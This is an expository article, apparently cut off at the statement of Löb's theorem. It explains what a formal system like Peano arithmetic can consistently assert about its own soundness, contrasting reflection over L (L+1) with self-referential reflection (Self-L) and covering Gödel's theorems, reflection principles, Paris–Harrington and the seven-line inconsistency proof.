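# Adding "L is sound" and adding "L plus this axiom is sound": what a formal system can consistently say about its own reliability

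## What does it mean to believe that a formal system is sound?

A formal system is a fixed list of axioms together with rules for deriving further sentences from them, so a machine can check any proposed proof line by line. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. The claim that a particular system is sound is itself a mathematical claim, and since the 1930s logicians have studied the effect of adding such claims to the system as new axioms. The effect depends on whether the new axiom covers only the original system or also itself, a distinction that ordinary language tends to blur. If L is a sound system, then adding the axiom "L is sound" gives a consistent system that proves more than L does. Adding the axiom "L together with this very axiom is sound" instead gives a system that proves every sentence, including 0 = 1. This difference matters to the question of whether a reasoner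 can both rely on its own reasoning and affirm that the reasoning is reliable.

### Theorems and truths

L stands for any consistent theory with a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has symbols for zero, successor (the next number up), addition, multiplication and the usual logical words. A handful of axioms govern how successor, addition and multiplication behave. PA also has an induction axiom for every formula φ(x): if φ holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes, we can check mechanically whether a given sentence is one of them.

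A theorem of L is a sentence with a proof in L. L is consistent if it proves no contradiction. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so a system is inconsistent exactly when it proves every sentence.

A sentence of arithmetic is true if it holds of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, whatever axioms anyone has chosen. Provability, by contrast, is relative to a system, and a sentence with no proof in L has a trivial proof in the system that adds it to L as an axiom. L may fail to prove a true sentence, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that this always happens: for some sentence, L proves neither it nor its negation, and one of the two must be true. L may also prove a false sentence, but only if at least one of its axioms is false, because the rules of logic never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The usual reason for thinking PA sound is that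 its axioms hold of the natural numbers, so its theorems must too.

That last argument is about PA. When someone derives in PA that there are infinitely many primes, however, the result is about primes and doesn't mention PA. Logicians call this the difference between using a system and mentioning it. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, ties accepting a system to using it in this sense. He remarks that he never really uses the axioms of group theory, and he requires that one be able to call a system one accepts sound without qualification. Group theory fails that test because its axioms describe many different structures, so its theorems have no single subject matter to be true of, whereas PA has an intended one.

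Someone who uses PA comes to believe its theorems one at a time, as the proofs come in. Believing that PA is sound means believing that everything it proves is true, including theorems whose proofs nobody will ever write down. A person could use PA for a lifetime without forming this belief. Although a user of PA already accepts whatever PA proves, the belief that PA is sound has further consequences that PA alone does not prove. Explaining why requires a way to express claims about proofs in the language of arithmetic.

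### Putting claims about proofs into arithmetic

The language of PA is about numbers, so to express claims about proofs in it, Gödel gave every symbol, formula and proof a code number. A machine can compute the number from the expression and the expression from the number. Let ⌜φ⌝ be the numeral for the code of φ. A machine can also decide whether a given sequence of formulas is a proof in L of a given sentence, so there is an arithmetical formula Prf_L(x, y) that is true exactly when x codes a proof in L of the sentence with code y. For any particular numbers x and y, L proves by calculation either Prf_L(x, y), if it is true, or its negation, if it is false.

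From this formula one gets provability:

□_L φ is the sentence "there is a number x such that Prf_L(x, ⌜φ⌝)".

□_L φ is an existence claim about numbers, and it is true exactly when φ has a proof in L. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* cautions that the box is slightly misleading, because φ appears to be part of □_L φ when only the numeral for its code occurs there.

Three facts about the box do nearly all the work in this subject. Martin Löb isolated them in 1955, simplifying a clumsier list from a 1939 textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays, and logicians know them as the derivability conditions. For PA the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives them in this form:

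1. If L proves φ, then L proves □_L φ.
2. L proves □_L(φ → ψ) → (□_L φ → □_L ψ).
3. L proves □_L φ → □_L □_L φ.

The first condition, necessitation, holds because a proof of φ has some code number n, and L can verify by calculation that n codes a proof of φ. The second holds because putting a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ one after the other, then adding ψ as a last line, gives a proof of ψ. The arithmetic of joining the two codes is simple enough for L to carry out in general. The third condition is the first one proved inside L, which is tedious and takes about a dozen pages for PA.

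Necessitation is a rule about sentences that L has proved, and it is easy to confuse with two stronger claims. One is the implication φ → □_L φ, which means that if φ is true then L proves it. The other is the reverse implication □_L φ → φ, which means that if L proves φ then φ is true. This reverse implication is a soundness claim, and the three conditions do not supply it.

The conditions do not uniquely determine provability either. *The Unprovability of Consistency* includes an exercise to show that the formula for "x codes a sentence" satisfies all three, although many sentences have no proof. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser devised an alternative provability formula that, for a consistent L, is true of exactly the same sentences as the ordinary one. If consistency is defined using Rosser's formula, L does prove its own "consistency". What L can prove about itself therefore depends on how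 the claim is expressed, and here the box always stands for the ordinary formula.

One more tool is needed. The diagonal lemma shows that self-reference, or something close enough to it, is available in arithmetic. For any formula A(x) in the language of L there is a sentence D such that

L proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

People often describe D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the lemma gives a provable equivalence, so the two sides must agree in truth value, but it does not make them the same in meaning. The equivalence is enough for every proof in this subject. Applying the lemma to "x has no proof in L" gives Gödel's sentence G, which L proves equivalent to the claim that G has no proof in L. If L proved G, it would also prove □_L G by necessitation and the negation of □_L G by the equivalence. So a consistent L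 does not prove G.

Let Con(L) be the sentence ¬□_L(0 = 1), which is true exactly when L is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that if L is consistent, L does not prove Con(L). The idea is that the argument about G just given is elementary enough to carry out within L, so L proves Con(L) → G. If L also proved Con(L), it would prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

The theorem limits what L can prove, but it does not make the consistency of L unknowable. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in 1936, using a form of induction that goes beyond PA. Even if a consistent system could prove its own consistency, the proof would give a doubter no reason to believe it, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the statement of its own consistency.

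### A consistent theory with a false axiom

Consistency is much weaker than soundness. The standard example, which comes from the second incompleteness theorem, is the theory T formed by adding to PA the axiom ¬Con(PA), which amounts to "PA is inconsistent".

T, which is PA plus the axiom ¬Con(PA), is consistent if PA is. If T proved a contradiction, PA alone would refute the added axiom and so prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. But T is not sound, because PA has no proof of 0 = 1 and the added axiom is therefore false.

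A theory can assert that a certain number exists, when no such number does, without contradicting itself. For each particular number n, T proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, but T also proves that some number does. A proof is always finite, so it can use only finitely many of these theorems, and no finite set of them contradicts the existence claim. Logicians explain this with nonstandard models, which are structures that satisfy all the axioms of PA but contain extra "infinite" elements after all the ordinary numbers. In a model of T, one of those extra elements satisfies the formula for "x codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". The axioms of PA allow such structures, so they are consistent with the claim that such a proof exists.

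The simplest existence claims are Σ1 sentences, which have the form "there is a number with property P", where a finite calculation can check whether any given number has P. L is Σ1-sound if every Σ1 sentence it proves is true. Soundness implies Σ1-soundness, which implies consistency. But a consistent system need not be Σ1-sound. T is consistent, yet it proves ¬Con(PA), which is a false Σ1 sentence.

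Σ1-soundness matters here because □_L φ is a Σ1 sentence. If L is Σ1-sound and proves □_L φ, then some natural number codes a proof of φ, so L proves φ. Without Σ1-soundness this inference fails, and T is again an example. Any proof in PA is also a proof in T, so T proves that T is inconsistent, and therefore proves □_T φ for every sentence φ. But T is consistent, so it does not prove every φ, and some of the sentences □_T φ that it proves are false.

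### Four ways to write "L is sound"

Logicians have used four different statements, or families of statements, to express the reliability of L. Halbach sets them side by side.

| Name | Statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, Con(L) | ¬□_L(0 = 1) | L does not prove 0 = 1 |
| Local reflection, Rfn(L) | □_L φ → φ, for each sentence φ | if φ has a proof in L, then φ |
| Uniform reflection, RFN(L) | ∀x □_L φ(x) → ∀x φ(x), for each formula φ(x) | if L proves φ(n) for each number n, then φ holds of every number |
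| Global reflection | ∀x (x codes a sentence provable in L → True(x)) | everything L proves is true |

Consistency is the minimum requirement for soundness. It follows from local reflection, because taking φ to be 0 = 1 gives the axiom □_L(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and since 0 ≠ 1, we get ¬□_L(0 = 1). But consistency does not guarantee local reflection. Con(T) is true, yet the local reflection axiom for T and the sentence ¬Con(PA) is false, because T proves ¬Con(PA), which is false.

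Uniform reflection goes further than local reflection on generalisations. Suppose, as before, that L proves of each particular n that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in L. Local reflection applies to each of these theorems separately. Uniform reflection lets us infer the general statement from the provability of every instance. Here the general statement is Con(L), which a consistent L does not prove on its own. Halbach observes that uniform reflection looks less like a plain statement of soundness than local reflection does, because it adds a principle for inferring a generalisation from infinitely many provable instances.

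Only the last row of the table matches the English sentence "everything L proves is true". It is a single sentence, and the natural one to add to L, but L cannot express it in its own language because of the word "true". Kreisel and Lévy explained why in *Reflection principles and their use for establishing the complexity of axiomatic systems* (1968), the source of the names "local" and "global" in Halbach's account. In the passage that Halbach quotes, they write that a single statement would require a definition of truth for the sentences of L, and they use a theorem of Alfred Tarski to show that L has no such definition.

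Tarski's theorem follows quickly from the diagonal lemma. Suppose the language of L had a formula True(x) for which L proved True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ, for every sentence φ. Applying the lemma to ¬True(x) gives a sentence λ such that L proves λ ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝), an arithmetical version of the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". But by assumption L also proves True(⌜λ⌝) ↔ λ. L then proves that True(⌜λ⌝) is equivalent to its own negation, so L is inconsistent. Therefore a consistent L has no such formula.

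Kreisel and Lévy get round this by replacing the single sentence "whatever L proves is true" with a list of axioms, □_L φ → φ for each sentence φ of the language. These axioms don't need the word "true", because where the global principle would call φ true, the local axiom has φ itself as its second half. The list is infinite, but a computer can generate it, as it can the induction axioms of PA.

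Using a list of axioms does lose something, because a proof has finitely many lines and can use only finitely many of them, and no single sentence of L's own language can express the whole list. The difficulty disappears for limited classes of sentences. Arithmetic can define truth for Σ1 sentences, for example, so one sentence can state that L is Σ1-sound. Stating full soundness in one sentence requires adding a new symbol for truth to the language. That symbol needs axioms of its own, and as Halbach stresses, how much global reflection then proves depends heavily on those axioms.

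### L+1 and Self-L

With local reflection available, there are two ways to turn "the system is sound" into new axioms.

L+1 has all the axioms of L and, for each sentence φ, the axiom □_L φ → φ.

Self-L has all the axioms of L and, for each sentence φ, the axiom □_Self-L φ → φ.

L+1 and Self-L differ only in the subscript on the box. The new axioms concern proofs from the old axioms in L+1, and proofs from the old and new axioms together in Self-L. When L is PA, the two systems are called PA+1 and Self-PA. These names come from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who contrasted the two systems with PA in *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, a blog post of 19 August 2008.

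Self-L is well defined, although its definition looks circular because its axioms use a formula for provability in Self-L, and that formula depends on the axioms. The diagonal lemma resolves the circularity. A slightly more general version of the lemma, which applies to formulas with a free variable, yields a formula B(x) that L proves equivalent to "x codes a sentence provable from the axioms of L together with all sentences of the form B(⌜φ⌝) → φ". When those sentences are added to L as axioms, B(x) expresses provability in the resulting system, which is Self-L. Self-L therefore has a computable list of axioms, and any problem with it does not come from how it is defined.

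L+1 and Self-L are different systems. Yudkowsky considered the objection that PA+1, because it contains PA and asserts that PA is sound, is in effect asserting its own soundness. He answered that PA and PA+1 are different systems with different theorems. For example, Con(PA) follows from the new axioms by the one-line argument given above, but has no proof in PA. The claim that PA is sound is therefore different from the claim that PA+1 is sound. The new axioms of PA+1 cover only what PA proves, so they do not apply to a proof that uses one of them.

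Nobody has found a false theorem of PA, and there is good reason to think that none exists. PA's proofs use first-order logic, which does not derive falsehoods from truths. So "whatever is provable is true" seems to be a true premise, and adding a true premise to a trustworthy theory should be safe. This reasoning is correct for L+1. If L is sound, every axiom □_L φ → φ is true, and a system with only true axioms proves only truths. Self-L seems to rest on the same idea, yet it proves 0 = 1, which is the puzzle that prompted Yudkowsky's post.

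True axioms cannot prove 0 = 1, so at least one of Self-L's axioms must be false. If L is sound, its own axioms are true, so any false one must be among those that Self-L adds. One such axiom is □_Self-L(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, which is false because Self-L proves 0 = 1 but 0 does not equal 1. The evidence for trusting PA doesn't support the corresponding axiom of Self-PA, because it was evidence about proofs from PA's axioms, and Self-PA has others. Oddly, Self-L's axiom is false only because Self-L proves 0 = 1, which it does only because it has axioms of this kind.

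## What does adding "L is sound" to L prove, and when is the result consistent?

L+1 adds the axiom □_L φ → φ for each sentence φ, so if L+1 proves that L proves φ, it also proves φ. This adds little, because a Σ1-sound L that proves □_L φ already proves φ. The new theorems come from the contrapositive, which is that if φ is false, then L does not prove φ. A consistent L cannot prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in L. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so such a proof would also let L prove its own consistency, which a consistent L cannot do.

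### What L+1 proves

As the previous section showed, the contrapositive of the axiom for 0 = 1 yields Con(L). L proves Con(L) → G, where G is Gödel's sentence for L, so L+1 also proves G.

The same step works again. L+1 now has Con(L) as a theorem, so it refutes ¬Con(L), and the reflection axiom for ¬Con(L) yields the conclusion that L does not prove ¬Con(L). A system becomes inconsistent when we add an axiom to it exactly when the system refutes that axiom. So L+1 has proved that L + Con(L) is consistent. To continue, define

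Con_1(L) = Con(L), and Con_{n+1}(L) = Con(L + Con_n(L)).

Freund (2020), in *A mathematical commitment without computational strength*, uses this argument to derive every sentence on the list from local reflection over PA. The implication from Con_n to Con_{n+1} is the contrapositive of the reflection axiom for ¬Con_n. If L + Con_n(L) is consistent, it does not prove Con_{n+1}(L), since that would be a proof of its own consistency. L+1 is therefore stronger than L + Con(L), and than L plus any one sentence on the list.

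If L+1 is consistent, it does not prove Con(L+1), because the second incompleteness theorem applies to L+1 as it does to L. Whether L+1 is consistent depends on L.

### The argument from soundness

If L is sound, then every new axiom □_L φ → φ is true. If L proves φ, then φ is true because L is sound, so the implication holds. If L does not prove φ, then □_L φ is false and the implication holds trivially. Every axiom of L+1 is therefore true, so L+1 is sound and hence consistent.

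The argument assumes that L is sound, so it gives someone who doubts L no reason to stop doubting it. It also uses the notion of truth for every sentence in the language of L, which, by Tarski's theorem, L cannot define. Formalizing the argument therefore requires a richer theory, such as set theory or arithmetic with a truth predicate.

This argument assumes that L is sound, so it doesn't apply if L has even one false axiom. L+1 may still be consistent in that case.

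### Σ1-soundness is enough for local reflection

If L is Σ1-sound, then L+1 is consistent. The proof starts from the fact that a derivation of a contradiction in L+1 is finite, so it uses only finitely many reflection axioms. Suppose it uses two, the ones for φ_1 and φ_2. Then L refutes their conjunction, which means that L proves at least one of them false. An implication is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so

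L proves (□_L φ_1 ∧ ¬φ_1) ∨ (□_L φ_2 ∧ ¬φ_2).

1. It follows that L proves □_L φ_1 ∨ □_L φ_2. This is a Σ1 sentence, because it amounts to "some number codes a proof of φ_1 or a proof of φ_2".
2. L is Σ1-sound, so the sentence is true, and L really does prove φ_1 or φ_2. Say it proves φ_1.
3. Then L refutes the left-hand case above, which includes ¬φ_1. Only the right-hand case remains, so L proves □_L φ_2 and ¬φ_2.
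4. □_L φ_2 is itself a Σ1 sentence that L proves, so it is true, and L proves φ_2.
5. L now proves both φ_2 and ¬φ_2, which is impossible, because a Σ1-sound system is consistent.

With more axioms, the argument takes more rounds. Each round finds one φ_i that L actually proves and eliminates its case, until no cases remain and L itself is inconsistent. The proof requires L to be correct only about which sentences L proves, and it does not depend on whether φ_1 or φ_2 is true.

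Another way to see this is through Solomon Feferman's theorem that every theorem of L+1 follows from L together with some true Π1 sentences. A Π1 sentence has the form "every number has property P", where a finite calculation can check P for each number, so Π1 sentences are the negations of Σ1 sentences. *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (Kolmakov 2019) proves Feferman's theorem in a few lines. Each axiom that L+1 adds to L has the form □_L φ → φ. If L proves φ, then L also proves □_L φ → φ, and the axiom adds nothing. If L does not prove φ, then ¬□_L φ is a true Π1 sentence, and □_L φ → φ follows from it.

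If L is Σ1-sound, adding true Π1 sentences to it cannot cause a contradiction. If it did, L would prove the negation of a finite conjunction of those sentences, which is a false Σ1 sentence. The same reasoning shows that L+1 is Σ1-sound. If L plus a true Π1 sentence π proves a Σ1 sentence σ, then L proves "¬π or σ", which is also Σ1 and therefore true. Since π is true, σ must be true.

No algorithm decides what L proves, so there is no general way to tell which of the two cases holds for a given φ. Feferman's theorem therefore provides no usable list of Π1 axioms to replace local reflection, but it does limit what L+1 can prove.

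### Consistency is not enough

The theory T from the previous section, PA plus the false axiom ¬Con(PA), is consistent but contradicts its own reflection axioms. The contradiction takes two lines:

1. T proves its own inconsistency, □_T(0 = 1), as the previous section showed.
2. The reflection axiom □_T(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 then gives 0 = 1.

Adding even the weakest soundness claim, Con(T), to T produces a contradiction, although Con(T) is true. Adding the false sentence ¬Con(T) does not. *The consistency of inconsistency claims*, an Oxford University Press blog post on the second incompleteness theorem, notes how odd this is and suggests that when we think a theory is consistent but are unsure whether it is true, it might be safer to add the claim that it is inconsistent. This is right only if the sole aim is to avoid contradiction. T already has a false axiom, and the contradiction that follows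 from adding Con(T) exposes it.

A theory can also be consistent with its own consistency statement and still contradict local reflection. Let U be PA plus the axiom "PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent". This axiom is also false, but U + Con(U) is consistent because PA + Con(PA) proves Con(U) and, by the second incompleteness theorem, does not refute the added axiom. The reflection axioms for U lead to a contradiction in one more step than before. From its added axiom, U proves that PA proves ¬Con(PA), and therefore proves □_U ¬Con(PA). Reflection then gives ¬Con(PA), which means that PA proves 0 = 1. Since U extends PA, this implies □_U(0 = 1), and a second use of reflection gives 0 = 1.

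As Kolmakov records, L+1 is consistent if and only if L together with all the sentences Con_1(L), Con_2(L) and so on is consistent. T fails this condition because it conflicts with Con_1(T), and U fails it because it conflicts with Con_2(U).

Σ1-soundness guarantees that L is consistent with the whole list, but some theories are consistent with their lists without being Σ1-sound. One example is PA plus "ZF is inconsistent", where ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual axiomatic basis for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the added axiom is a false Σ1 sentence, but ZF plus this axiom is still consistent by the second incompleteness theorem. Set theory can define truth for arithmetic, so ZF plus the axiom proves that every theorem of PA plus the axiom is true, and hence proves all its reflection axioms. Since ZF plus the axiom is consistent, these reflection axioms cannot lead to a contradiction.

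A consistency proof for L+1 therefore does not show that L is right, even about simple existence claims.

### Uniform reflection needs a stronger condition

Each uniform reflection axiom is the claim that if L proves φ(n) for every natural number n, then φ holds of every natural number. These axioms are also true if L is sound, because every φ(n) that L proves is then true, and the natural numbers are exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on. A sound L therefore stays consistent when they are added, as it does with local reflection.

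Σ1-soundness no longer suffices. Halbach mentions a counterexample that uses a new predicate symbol P. Let V be PA plus the axiom P(n) for each number n and the axiom "some x is not P".

V is consistent, because a proof can use only finitely many of the axioms P(n). If N is the largest number in those axioms, we can take P(x) to mean "x is at most N". Every axiom used in the proof is then true of the natural numbers, including "some x is not P", so the theorem is true too. The truth of a theorem without the symbol P doesn't depend on what P means, so every purely arithmetical theorem of V is true. V is therefore Σ1-sound, and local reflection over V is consistent by the proof above.

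Uniform reflection over V is inconsistent. PA proves that every sentence P(n) is an axiom of V, and hence that V proves P(n) for every n. The uniform reflection axiom for P then gives "every x is P", which contradicts the last axiom of V. Each finite part of V is true of the natural numbers under some interpretation of P, but no single interpretation makes all of V true of them. Local reflection gives each sentence P(n) separately and does not combine them into "every x is P".

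### How much the soundness claims add

Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) note in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* that Con(L), the statement that L is consistent, is equivalent to both local and uniform reflection restricted to simple universal claims (Π1 sentences). If a Π1 sentence π is false, L can verify a counterexample by calculation and so prove ¬π. L can prove this fact about itself, written ¬π → □_L ¬π. So if π were false and L proved it, L would be inconsistent. Given Con(L), then, any Π1 sentence that L proves must be true.

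Local reflection over all sentences yields more Π1 theorems than Con(L) does, since it yields all of Con_1(L), Con_2(L) and so on. Goryachev's theorem is that every Π1 sentence it yields follows from L and these statements. In the form Freund uses for PA, every Π1 sentence that PA+1 proves follows from PA together with the sentences Con_n(PA). Many well-known open problems are Π1 sentences, including Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If PA+1 proves Goldbach's conjecture, then PA plus finitely many of these consistency statements proves it too.

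The case of a single reflection axiom shows why. Suppose L plus □_L φ → φ proves a Π1 sentence π. Then L proves that if π is false, this axiom must be false too:

L proves ¬π → (□_L φ ∧ ¬φ).

We now reason in L and assume ¬π. This gives □_L φ directly, and it gives □_L ¬π because ¬π is a Σ1 sentence. L proves that ¬π implies ¬φ, so □_L ¬φ follows. L then proves both φ and ¬φ, which contradicts Con(L). So L proves Con(L) → π, which means that the reflection axiom contributes no more than Con(L) to proving π. By the same reasoning with k rounds, a proof that uses k reflection axioms needs at most Con_k(L). The argument has the same structure as the consistency proof for L+1, with formal consistency statements in place of Σ1-soundness.

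The comparison is different for more complex sentences. Logicians rank arithmetical sentences by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate at the front. A Σ2 sentence has the form "there is an x such that for every y, R(x, y)", where a calculation can check R. *On the conservation results for local reflection principles* (2023) restates Lev Beklemishev's theorem that, for every class in this ranking except Π1, L plus the reflection axioms for sentences of that class proves every sentence of the class that L+1 proves. Π1 is the exception because its reflection axioms amount only to Con(L), which does not imply Con_2(L) or the rest.

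For each class Σn with n ≥ 2, no finite number of extra axioms can replace the local reflection axioms, as *Slow Reflection* (2016) notes for PA. Finitely many axioms are enough to replace uniform reflection for the same classes.

Freund found that the Σ2 part of local reflection over PA is equivalent to a principle about finite trees in which each node has either no children or a left child and a right child. One tree embeds in another if it fits inside in a way that respects this branching. The principle says that any collection of such trees that a computer program can list contains finitely many trees such that every tree in the collection has at least one of them embedded in it. PA+1 proves this for each collection separately. PA does not prove every case, and the only known proof that it doesn't relies on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

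### What local reflection leaves out

L+1 proves □_L σ → σ for each Σ1 sentence σ, but it need not prove the single arithmetic sentence "L is Σ1-sound". PA+1, for example, does not prove "PA is Σ1-sound". Kolmakov shows that induction restricted to Σ1 formulas, which is much less than PA has, is enough to formalise the argument that L+1 is consistent if L is Σ1-sound. So PA plus "PA is Σ1-sound" proves Con(PA+1). If PA+1 proved "PA is Σ1-sound", it would therefore prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

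Uniform reflection over PA does prove the sentence, so it also proves Con(PA+1) and is strictly stronger than local reflection. Local reflection proves infinitely many separate theorems, one for each σ, but not the general statement.

Another difference is that PA+1 has the same provably total functions as PA. A computable function is provably total in a theory if the theory proves, for some program computing it, that the program halts on every input. By Feferman's theorem, anything PA+1 proves follows from PA and some true Π1 sentence π, and as Freund explains, adding a true Π1 axiom never adds a provably total function. Suppose PA + π proves that a program f always halts. A new program can run f while searching for a counterexample to π, and stop when f halts or a counterexample is found. PA alone proves that this new program always halts. Since π is true, there is no counterexample to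 find, so the new program computes the same function as f.

### Uniform reflection and induction up to ε0

Kreisel and Lévy showed that uniform reflection over PA is equivalent to a form of induction that extends past the natural numbers, up to the ordinal ε0.

Ordinals extend counting into the infinite. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2, and later ω·2, ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The ordinal ε0 is the first one beyond all such towers of ω. Every ordinal below ε0 has a finite expression built from 0, addition and powers of ω, so we can code these ordinals as numbers and a machine can compare any two. Induction up to ε0 is then a list of arithmetical axioms, one for each formula ψ: if ψ holds of each ordinal below ε0 whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then ψ holds of every ordinal below ε0.

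Gentzen showed that PA proves induction up to each particular ordinal below ε0. The proofs get longer as the ordinals get larger, and no single proof in PA covers them all. But PA does prove that for every ordinal α below ε0, PA proves induction up to α. Uniform reflection turns this into induction up to every α below ε0, which is induction up to ε0.

The converse requires a proof, using induction up to ε0, that PA's theorems are true. Arithmetic has no truth definition that covers all formulas, so we can't simply check that each line of a proof is true. It does have one for formulas of any fixed complexity, but a proof of a simple theorem may use very complicated lemmas. Gentzen's method, cut elimination, removes them. Freund describes how logicians first rewrite the finite proof as an infinite tree, in which simple steps replace the induction axioms, and then eliminate the lemmas. The resulting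 tree has an ordinal height below ε0. *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022) outlines how induction on this height then shows that every line of the new proof is true.

Ordinary induction is related to reflection in the same way, starting from a weaker system. Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) deals with functions that simple loops can compute, and it allows induction only on properties that such computations can check. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) reports Kreisel and Lévy's proof that PRA plus uniform reflection over PRA has exactly the same theorems as PA. So PA, which has full induction, already proves the axioms that express PRA's soundness.

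### The Paris–Harrington theorem

Uniform reflection over PA also proves a theorem of ordinary combinatorics that PA does not. In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington considered a small change to Ramsey's theorem. PA proves the finite version of Ramsey's theorem: for any e, r and k, if M is large enough, then every colouring of the e-element subsets of {1, …, M} with r colours has a set H of at least k numbers whose e-element subsets all have the same colour.

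Paris and Harrington added the condition that the number of members in H must be at least as large as H's smallest member. The set {3, 8, 20} meets this condition and {4, 8, 20} does not. The strengthened theorem is still true, but PA does not prove it.

Uniform reflection supplies the missing step much as it does for ε0. For each particular e, PA proves the strengthened theorem, using induction on formulas that become more complex as e grows. PA also proves that such a proof exists for every e, so uniform reflection over PA gives the theorem for all e.

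PA+1 is too weak to prove the Paris–Harrington theorem. As Freund notes, adding the theorem to PA makes more functions provably total. One of them takes e, r and k to the smallest M that satisfies the theorem, and it grows faster than any function PA proves total. But PA+1 has the same provably total functions as PA.

The Paris–Harrington theorem also gives us a purely arithmetical theory, without the artificial predicate P, that meets the condition for local reflection but not the one for uniform reflection. Let W be PA plus the negation of the theorem. W has a false axiom, but it is Σ1-sound. If W proved a false Σ1 sentence σ, then PA plus the true Π1 sentence ¬σ would prove the Paris–Harrington theorem, but adding true Π1 sentences to PA is not enough to prove it. W therefore stays consistent when all its local reflection axioms are added. Adding uniform reflection over W makes it inconsistent,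 because this includes uniform reflection over PA, which proves the Paris–Harrington theorem and so contradicts an axiom of W.

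## Why does the axiom "L plus this axiom is sound" lead to contradiction?

The axioms of Self-L are about the system that contains them. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post asked in the comments how to construct such a theory rigorously, in the language of PA and with a computable list of axioms. As the opening section noted, the diagonal lemma makes this construction possible. The same lemma also leads to the contradiction.

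### Writing an axiom that mentions itself

A reply to the reader's question made the task easier by replacing soundness with consistency, which takes only one sentence. L plus a sentence χ is consistent exactly when L does not refute χ, so "L + χ is consistent" amounts to the arithmetical claim ¬□_L ¬χ. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "L plus the sentence with code x is consistent" gives a sentence A such that

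L proves A ↔ Con(L + A).

Up to provable equivalence, A is the axiom "L plus this axiom is consistent". The consistency of L plus A is an ordinary claim about numbers, namely that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of L and the sentence with a certain code, which is the code of A.

Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, considers the same kind of axiom for an arbitrary axiom system and credits Stephen Kleene with a way to encode it. A system with this axiom can prove its own consistency in one line by citing the axiom. But the system may still be inconsistent, as Kleene, Rogers and Jeroslow each observed. Willard adds that such systems usually are inconsistent, although he has found exceptions among those with weaker axioms for arithmetic.

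Stating that a system is sound takes an infinite list of axioms, so defining Self-L requires a program that prints the list. Each axiom refers to proofs that use the list, so the program has to refer to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

1. For each number e, let Prov_e(x) be the arithmetical formula "x codes a sentence that has a proof from the axioms of L together with the sentences that program e prints". A machine can write out this formula once it has the number e.
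2. Let P be a program that takes a number e as input and prints the sentence Prov_e(⌜φ⌝) → φ for each sentence φ in turn.
3. By the recursion theorem, there is a number e such that program e, with no input, prints exactly what P prints when its input is e.

The sentences that this program e prints are the new axioms of Self-L, and Prov_e is the formula for provability in Self-L.

To find e, let d(p) be the program that runs a program p on p's own code. Let q be the program that takes the code of any program p, computes the code of d(p), and runs P on the result. Then d(q) runs q on q's own code, so it computes the code of d(q), which is its own code, and runs P on that. So e is the code of d(q). The proof of the diagonal lemma uses the same trick, with formulas in place of programs.

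The program only writes out formulas that contain the number e, so it can run without first computing what Self-L proves. A machine can also check whether a given sentence has the form Prov_e(⌜φ⌝) → φ, so Self-L has a computable list of axioms. This doesn't show that Self-L is consistent, because a computable list of axioms can contain falsehoods.

### A contradiction in seven lines

The shortest proof that Self-L is inconsistent appears in the slides by Halbach. It uses a sentence γ that is equivalent to "γ is not provable", where provable now means provable in Self-L. With □ for □_Self-L, Self-L proves each of the following:

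1. γ ↔ ¬□γ, by the diagonal lemma.
2. □γ → ¬γ, from line 1.
3. □γ → γ, which is one of the axioms of Self-L.
4. ¬□γ, because lines 2 and 3 show that □γ implies a contradiction.
5. γ, from lines 1 and 4.
6. □γ, by necessitation, since line 5 is a theorem.
7. A contradiction, from lines 4 and 6.

The proof uses factivity, the principle that what is provable is true, only in line 3, and only for a single sentence. It uses necessitation only in line 6, and it does not use the other two derivability conditions. As Halbach points out, this makes the assumptions much weaker than those of Löb's theorem.

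Necessitation holds for any system with enough arithmetic to check its own proofs. Self-L inherits that arithmetic from L, so one cannot remove necessitation from Self-L to avoid the contradiction.

The same seven lines do not produce a contradiction in L+1. The axioms of L+1 are about □_L, so first let γ be equivalent to ¬□_L γ. Lines 1 to 5 still work, and L+1 proves γ, which is Gödel's sentence for L. But line 6 fails because the proof of γ uses an axiom that L doesn't have. Necessitation gives only □_{L+1} γ, which is compatible with ¬□_L γ. If γ is instead equivalent to ¬□_{L+1} γ, line 3 fails because L+1 has no axiom □_{L+1} γ → γ. A contradiction requires lines 3 and 6 to use the same box, as they do in Self-L.

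### Löb's theorem

A contradiction implies every sentence, so the short proof shows that Self-L proves 2 + 2 = 5. Löb's theorem gives the same result without first deriving a contradiction, and it shows that the single axiom □(2 + 2 = 5) → 2 + 2 = 5 is enough.

Let M be any theory that includes L and has a computable list of axioms, so that M can be L, L+1 or Self-L. From here on, □ means provability in M. Löb's theorem, which he published in 1955, is:

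If M proves □φ → φ, then M proves φ.

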